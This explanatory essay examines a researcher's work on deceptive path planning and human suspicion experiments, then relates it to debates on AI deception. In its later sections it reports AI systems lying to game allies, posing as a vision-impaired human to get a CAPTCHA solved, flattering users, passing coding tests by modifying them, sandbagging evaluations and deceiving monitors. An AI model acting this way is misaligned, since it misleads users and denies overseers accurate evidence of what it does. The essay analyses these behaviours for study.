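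| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 81.6% | 14.6 steps |

Participants took almost twice as long to flag a deceptive agent as one going straight to a dangerous goal, but they flagged nearly as many in the end. The paper's abstract says that people found the generated behaviours significantly more suspicious than the baselines. Measured by how often participants flagged an agent, this is true only in comparison with harmless agents, because participants flagged agents going straight to a dangerous goal most often of all. After pressing "Suspicious", participants watched loitering agents for an average of about eight actions before pressing "Stop", compared with about four for deceptive agents.

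The delay is also less impressive than it looks, because detours make a journey longer. In their 2017 paper, Masters and Sardina argued that a deception should be judged by how close the agent gets to its goal, and by that standard the deceptive agents did only a little better. When participants became suspicious, the deceptive agents had taken 14 more steps than the direct agents but were about three steps nearer to a dangerous goal.

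The paper is unclear about whether any delay remains after adjusting for the length of the plan. At one point it says that the differences between behaviours hold up. Later it reports a test of the same question with F = 7.67 and p = 0.687, and these figures can't both be right. F compares the differences between the behaviours with the variation expected by chance, and in a study of this size an F of 7.67 would mean a p far below 0.001. A p of 0.687 would mean that there was no good evidence of a difference. (The paper also calls a result with p = 0.059 significant, although the usual cut-off is 0.05.)

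Other figures in the paper make the second reading more likely. The paper gives the time between the "Suspicious" and "Stop" presses both in actions and as a share of the whole plan, which implies that deceptive plans averaged roughly 42 steps and direct ones 21. If so, participants became suspicious about three-quarters of the way through both. This rough estimate suggests that the detours may have delayed suspicion mostly by making the plans longer.

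The high detection rates probably wouldn't carry over to everyday surveillance either. The researchers told participants that someone might have tampered with some of the robots, and four of the five behaviours involved a dangerous goal. In an airport, almost everybody is harmless. If one traveller in a thousand were a deceiver and guards performed as these participants did, they would flag about 260 innocent people for every deceiver they caught. The odds that participants would flag a harmless agent were also about 46 times as high in the delivery videos, which people found hard to follow, as in the hospital ones.

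It is also unclear whether participants detected deception or just noticed danger. They knew which outcomes were dangerous, and once a deceptive agent was close to its target, it behaved exactly like a direct one. Someone who pressed "Suspicious" at that point might not have noticed anything odd about the earlier detours. The study doesn't test extended goal recognition, because it used the standard recognition formula to design the agents' behaviours. Masters and colleagues leave a program that recognises suspicious behaviour to future work.

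Masters has also studied the opposite problem, when people aren't suspicious enough. King's College London lists her as co-investigator, with Sachini Weerawardhana, on the Leap of Faith project, which looked at what can persuade people to trust a system they have no previous knowledge or experience of. A deception filter would be such a system for most of its users.

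## How her view relates to the debate over deceptive advanced AI

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes a short comment by Masters. She named misinformation and disinformation, "whether intentional or accidental", as the biggest current threat from AI, but saw a greater danger in the companies that develop frontier AI. She accused them of pretending "that only they can protect us from the AI beast", and said it suits them to mystify non-specialists, overclaim what their products can do and hype the dangers because this keeps them in charge of future decisions.

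Her candidate statement for the AAMAS board is milder. Masters lists safety, misinformation and discrimination as public concerns that researchers should prioritise, and says that unintended consequences particularly interest her. She also calls autonomous agents "the way of the future" and wants her colleagues to embrace agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions).

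She has also co-organised a series of workshops on Rebellion and Disobedience in AI, or RaD-AI. Mirsky (2025), in *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI*, names her as one of seven organisers of the 2026 meeting. In their call for papers, the organisers write that most researchers assume a good agent follows its instructions and never deceives its operator, and they invite challenges to that assumption. Their examples of justified disobedience are mild: safety constraints in self-driving vehicles, and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) trained to avoid harmful output. The programme of the previous meeting, RaD-AI (2025), included talks on using GPT-4 to decide when a robot should reject a command and on generating lies to model insider threats.

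A co-organiser of the 2023 workshop described the subject as "very relevant for AI safety" in *CFP for Rebellion and Disobedience in AI workshop*. It is relevant, though a little awkwardly, because much safety research aims to keep AI systems from resisting human control. Open refusal conflicts less with that aim than deception does, since an operator who is refused can ask why or switch the machine off, while a deceived operator doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The call is a joint text, so it isn't good evidence of Masters's own view of machines that deceive their operators.

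Masters doesn't seem to have published a view on whether language models deceive people or how to detect it when they do. Her recent paper *Inside Deception* appeared in a volume with many papers on language models, but it is about how people get fooled. None of the comparisons that follow are hers.

### What counts as deception?

Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, surveyed over a dozen AI systems that had learned to deceive in training. Their main example was CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of its data and to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Park and colleagues found in the game transcripts that CICERO, playing as France, had agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced,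 CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. On another occasion, it explained a ten-minute technical failure by telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. When a journal published the paper in May 2024, several academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* objected to talk of machines deceiving anyone. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh said that AI systems have no concept of deceiving and no intention to do it. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought the definition avoided this problem because it covers only the effects of a system's behaviour.

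In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Masters's collaborator Sarkadi (2024) defines deception as intentionally making a target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. He worries most about fully autonomous deceptive agents, which would find their own reasons and methods for deceiving. He excludes scripted chatbots and "stochastic parrots", a nickname for language models that produce sentences without understanding them. Yet he also co-wrote the study in which Zhan and colleagues count false or misleading answers from language models as "banal" deception, so he evidently sees a use for a broader definition too.

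Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, try to make the philosophers' concept of deception precise enough for systems that learn. They use structural causal games, which combine diagrams and equations to show what each player decides, what those decisions affect and who gains. These let a researcher work out what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. Ward and colleagues derive conditions for deception that depend on the shape of the diagram, and use them to reduce deception in reinforcement learning agents and language models. In their language-model experiments, the goal that could lead to deception was to be *evaluated* as truthful, rather than to be truthful.

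A fourth approach comes from biologists' research on animal signals. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action at least potentially benefits the sender. To distinguish deception from error, they look at whether the misleading signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what receivers do. A model is mistaken if it invents a reference because it lacks the real one, but deceptive if it consistently invents references because they win users' trust.

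These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that his mistaken medical theory is correct, because the people rating its answers during training gave higher ratings to those they agreed with. Park and colleagues would call this deception, and so would Chen and colleagues if the chatbot did it reliably. Sarkadi would first need to know whether the chatbot believed the theory was false and meant to mislead. Masters's general definition, "the distortion of perceived reality", covers the case. But her fellowship is about strategic deception, which the Royal Academy of Engineering describes as deliberate, so in that work she would also need to answer Sarkadi's question.

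Chen and colleagues say their definition of deception needs no assumptions about a model's intentions, but its first condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so applying it still requires finding out what the model believes. Cohn pointed out in 2024 how hard this is. Checking whether a system's statements are true is much easier than checking whether it asserts only what it represents as true internally.

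### Deception nobody asked for

Masters's path planner deceives an observer on behalf of a person who gives it a goal and tells it to hide that goal. In learned deception, the developers specify only what the system will be rewarded for. The system learns to deceive during training because deception is rewarded, and the people it deceives may include the developers.

The resulting behaviour can look very similar. Park and colleagues describe AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, sending forces to an area as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. In Masters's terms this is simulation. A system that Meta trained to negotiate feigned interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up as a supposed compromise. Obtaining those items was a decoy goal that nobody had given the system. Meta's researchers reported that it had "learnt to deceive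 without any explicit human design".

Masters's concepts describe learned deception well, but they don't explain where it comes from. Chen and colleagues attribute it to an incentive from training, enough capability to carry out the deception, and a trigger, such as a gap in supervision. They include deceptive reinforcement learning among the possible incentives. Cao and colleagues' predecessors at Melbourne used that term for agents that people deliberately design to deceive, so designed and learned deception aren't entirely separate.

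Daniel Chavez Heras, a lecturer at King's, would blur the distinction further. He argued in the 2024 responses that developers had trained these systems in settings where deception is an advantage, and that the systems were working as intended. He asked whether the more deceptive party was the system that excels at Diplomacy or the company that told people it wouldn't lie to win. This is a strong objection to treating CICERO's deception as a surprise, because Meta wanted it to win a game in which lying helps, even though nobody specified the lies. The objection is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose users haven't agreed to play a bluffing game.

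Developers of such assistants still face the problem. Park and colleagues describe how GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" test for it by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. Chen and colleagues report that some versions of a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, tended to give overly accommodating replies that put users' satisfaction ahead of authenticity. We can't tell from such flattery whether the model planned to mislead anyone, as Sarkadi's definition requires, or training had merely favoured answers that please.

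Chen and colleagues say that deception can't be removed from an advanced system without damaging its intelligence. Masters and Sardina make a much weaker claim when they call deception a key indicator of intelligence. A system can be clever enough to deceive without doing so, just as a person can. Chen and colleagues also recommend ways to remove the incentives for deception, which would make little sense if they thought intelligence alone determined whether a system deceives.

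### Goals that aren't on the list

Goal recognition, as Masters uses it, starts with a list of possible goals and divides all the probability among them, so it produces an answer even if the real goal isn't on the list.

In the grid example from section 1, A lies ten steps east of the agent's start and B lies ten steps north. Suppose the agent is really going to an unlisted goal, C, ten steps west. After it has walked four steps west, A and B are both fourteen steps away. Each has a cost difference of 14 − 10 = +4, so each still gets a probability of 50%. An analyst who looked at the cost differences would notice that neither goal fits. But if C were six steps north, on the way to B, this check would fail too. After four steps north, B's cost difference is −4 and A's is +4, so with β at 1 the odds favor B by about 3,000 to 1, even though the agent is going to C.

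A general-purpose model's possible goals are much harder to list than a convoy's possible destinations, and the model may have no single stable goal.

Testers can still list some of the goals they suspect a model of having. Chen and colleagues mention language models that pass coding tests by modifying the tests. An observer could compare two goals for such a model, "fix the program" and "make the tests pass". As long as an honest fix is the easiest way to pass, both goals lead to the same actions, like two destinations on the same road. The actions differ only when changing the tests is easier. The goal that Ward and colleagues studied works the same way, because a model that aims to be evaluated as truthful has good reason to tell the truth while the evaluator can check. Testers will therefore learn most from situations in which the suspected goals require different actions. Although the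 map in Masters's work doesn't carry over to language models, this idea from her work applies to them quite well.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests leading models as observers on standard planning problems, without giving them worked examples, and compares them with a recognition program based on landmarks. The models all made things up, gave overconfident answers after seeing only a few actions, let an option's position influence their answers, and made errors even when they had seen a lot. The task supplied a list of candidate goals, so the results don't show whether a language model could write a list with the right goals in it. The study also used the models only to observe other agents. There seems to be little published work that applies goal recognition to a language-model agent that may be deceiving people.

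Even a complete list wouldn't provide feedback. The learning observer that Cao and colleagues tested could improve because it received the correct destination after every trip, whereas nobody learns a model's true goal at the end of a conversation. On a fully visible map, deception ends when the agent stops at its destination, but a chatbot that has flattered somebody for a year may never reach a point that reveals the deception.

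### Looking inside the model

Masters looks for deception in behaviour. In *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals*, she and her co-authors say that every deception leaves a trace, as forensic scientists say of every contact. For them, the trace is often conduct that exploits how the target forms beliefs.

*Inside Deception*, for example, lists warning signs of deception by repetition, which are the number of messages, the time between them, the number of sources, and how closely the messages match. In its model, each repeat from the same source adds less to the target's belief than the one before, while confirmation from a further source has a larger, linear effect. Someone could use a language model to send one false claim from fifty apparently unrelated accounts. A detector based on these signs could flag the pattern without knowing whether a person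 or a machine wrote the messages, so it is well suited to the threat Masters named in 2023.

Developers can record what happens inside an AI system, which investigators can't do with a smuggler. Park and colleagues describe early "AI lie detectors", which use a language model's internal activity to predict whether it represents a sentence as true, regardless of what it outputs. Chen and colleagues add methods of searching for internal features linked to deception. If these methods worked well, investigators could use them to learn what a model believes when its behaviour doesn't settle the question.

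Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some researchers treat that text as a stand-in for the model's beliefs and intentions. Chen and colleagues think it uncertain whether the text reflects genuine intention. Park and colleagues describe a model that gave an elaborate explanation for picking a particular suspect in a crime, although measurements showed that it had picked suspects by race.

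Chen and colleagues discuss how a model's behaviour can also mislead investigators through "sandbagging", in which the model deliberately does badly on a test to conceal what it can do. The agents that Masters and colleagues designed for their suspicion experiment also acted as if someone might be watching. But participants in that experiment could see a robot getting close to something dangerous, whereas a wrong answer on a test looks much the same whether the model is hiding an ability or lacks it.

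Masters's approach would still be needed even if there were a perfect lie detector. The detector would miss the problem in Castelfranchi's example, where advice software can play down a drug's side effects without saying anything false. A program that models a fallible person could wrongly conclude, like the patient, that the drug is safe, and comparing that conclusion with the full facts would expose the problem. Sarkadi's review of research on human deception partly supports this approach. He reports that outward cues, such as facial expressions, detect deception only slightly better than chance, and he favours methods that consider context and how people reason about each other's minds.

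Any detector may also lose value once developers train models against it. Chen and colleagues warn that monitoring can encourage deception aimed specifically at the monitor. The risk applies to both internal and behavioural monitors, and it would apply to Masters's filter too if a model could train against it.

### Was she right about the companies?

Outsiders can study a chatbot's behaviour, but they usually can't inspect the internal activity of a model that its developer keeps private. If internal monitoring becomes the main way to detect deception, developers will have even more control over the evidence. This makes Masters's 2023 complaint more relevant than when she made it.

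The CICERO case supports her distrust of what companies say about their products. Meta's researchers had said that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but people outside the company read the transcripts and found that it did. However, Meta had made its system sound safer than it was, not more dangerous. Her charge that developers overclaim their products' capabilities is less convincing now, since those capabilities have grown enormously since 2023.

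Developers are not the only ones giving these warnings. Most of the project leads and core contributors on the survey by Chen and colleagues work at Peking University, though the wider team includes employees of Alibaba, Tencent and Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Apollo Research Founder Warns 'It Better Be on Your Side'* (2026) reports a significant rise in incidents of AI deception and a warning by Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deception. Incident counts can rise partly because more people are using AI and looking for deception. Apollo Research also benefits when people take the subject seriously, but it isn't a frontier developer trying to stay in charge of AI policy.

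Some academics outside the companies don't share the alarm. Rovatsos told the Science Media Centre in 2024 that he was less convinced that machines able to deceive would escape human control, provided their designers were rigorous enough, and he called the discussion of long-term effects highly speculative. That fits Masters's suspicion of hype. But he also said that designers were not yet that rigorous and that systems were coming out without proper safety checks.

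A company can benefit from a true warning, so Masters's argument supports seeking evidence from people outside the companies but gives little reason to dismiss the danger, which she didn't call imaginary. The threat she ranked first among current ones is also different from learned deception. Park and colleagues separate learned deception from chatbots' accidental falsehoods and from people's use of AI for propaganda, because in neither of those cases is the AI system itself systematically manipulating anyone. Both kinds of threat can be serious at once, and a government that followed her advice about vested interests would want independent testers to have access to the models for either.
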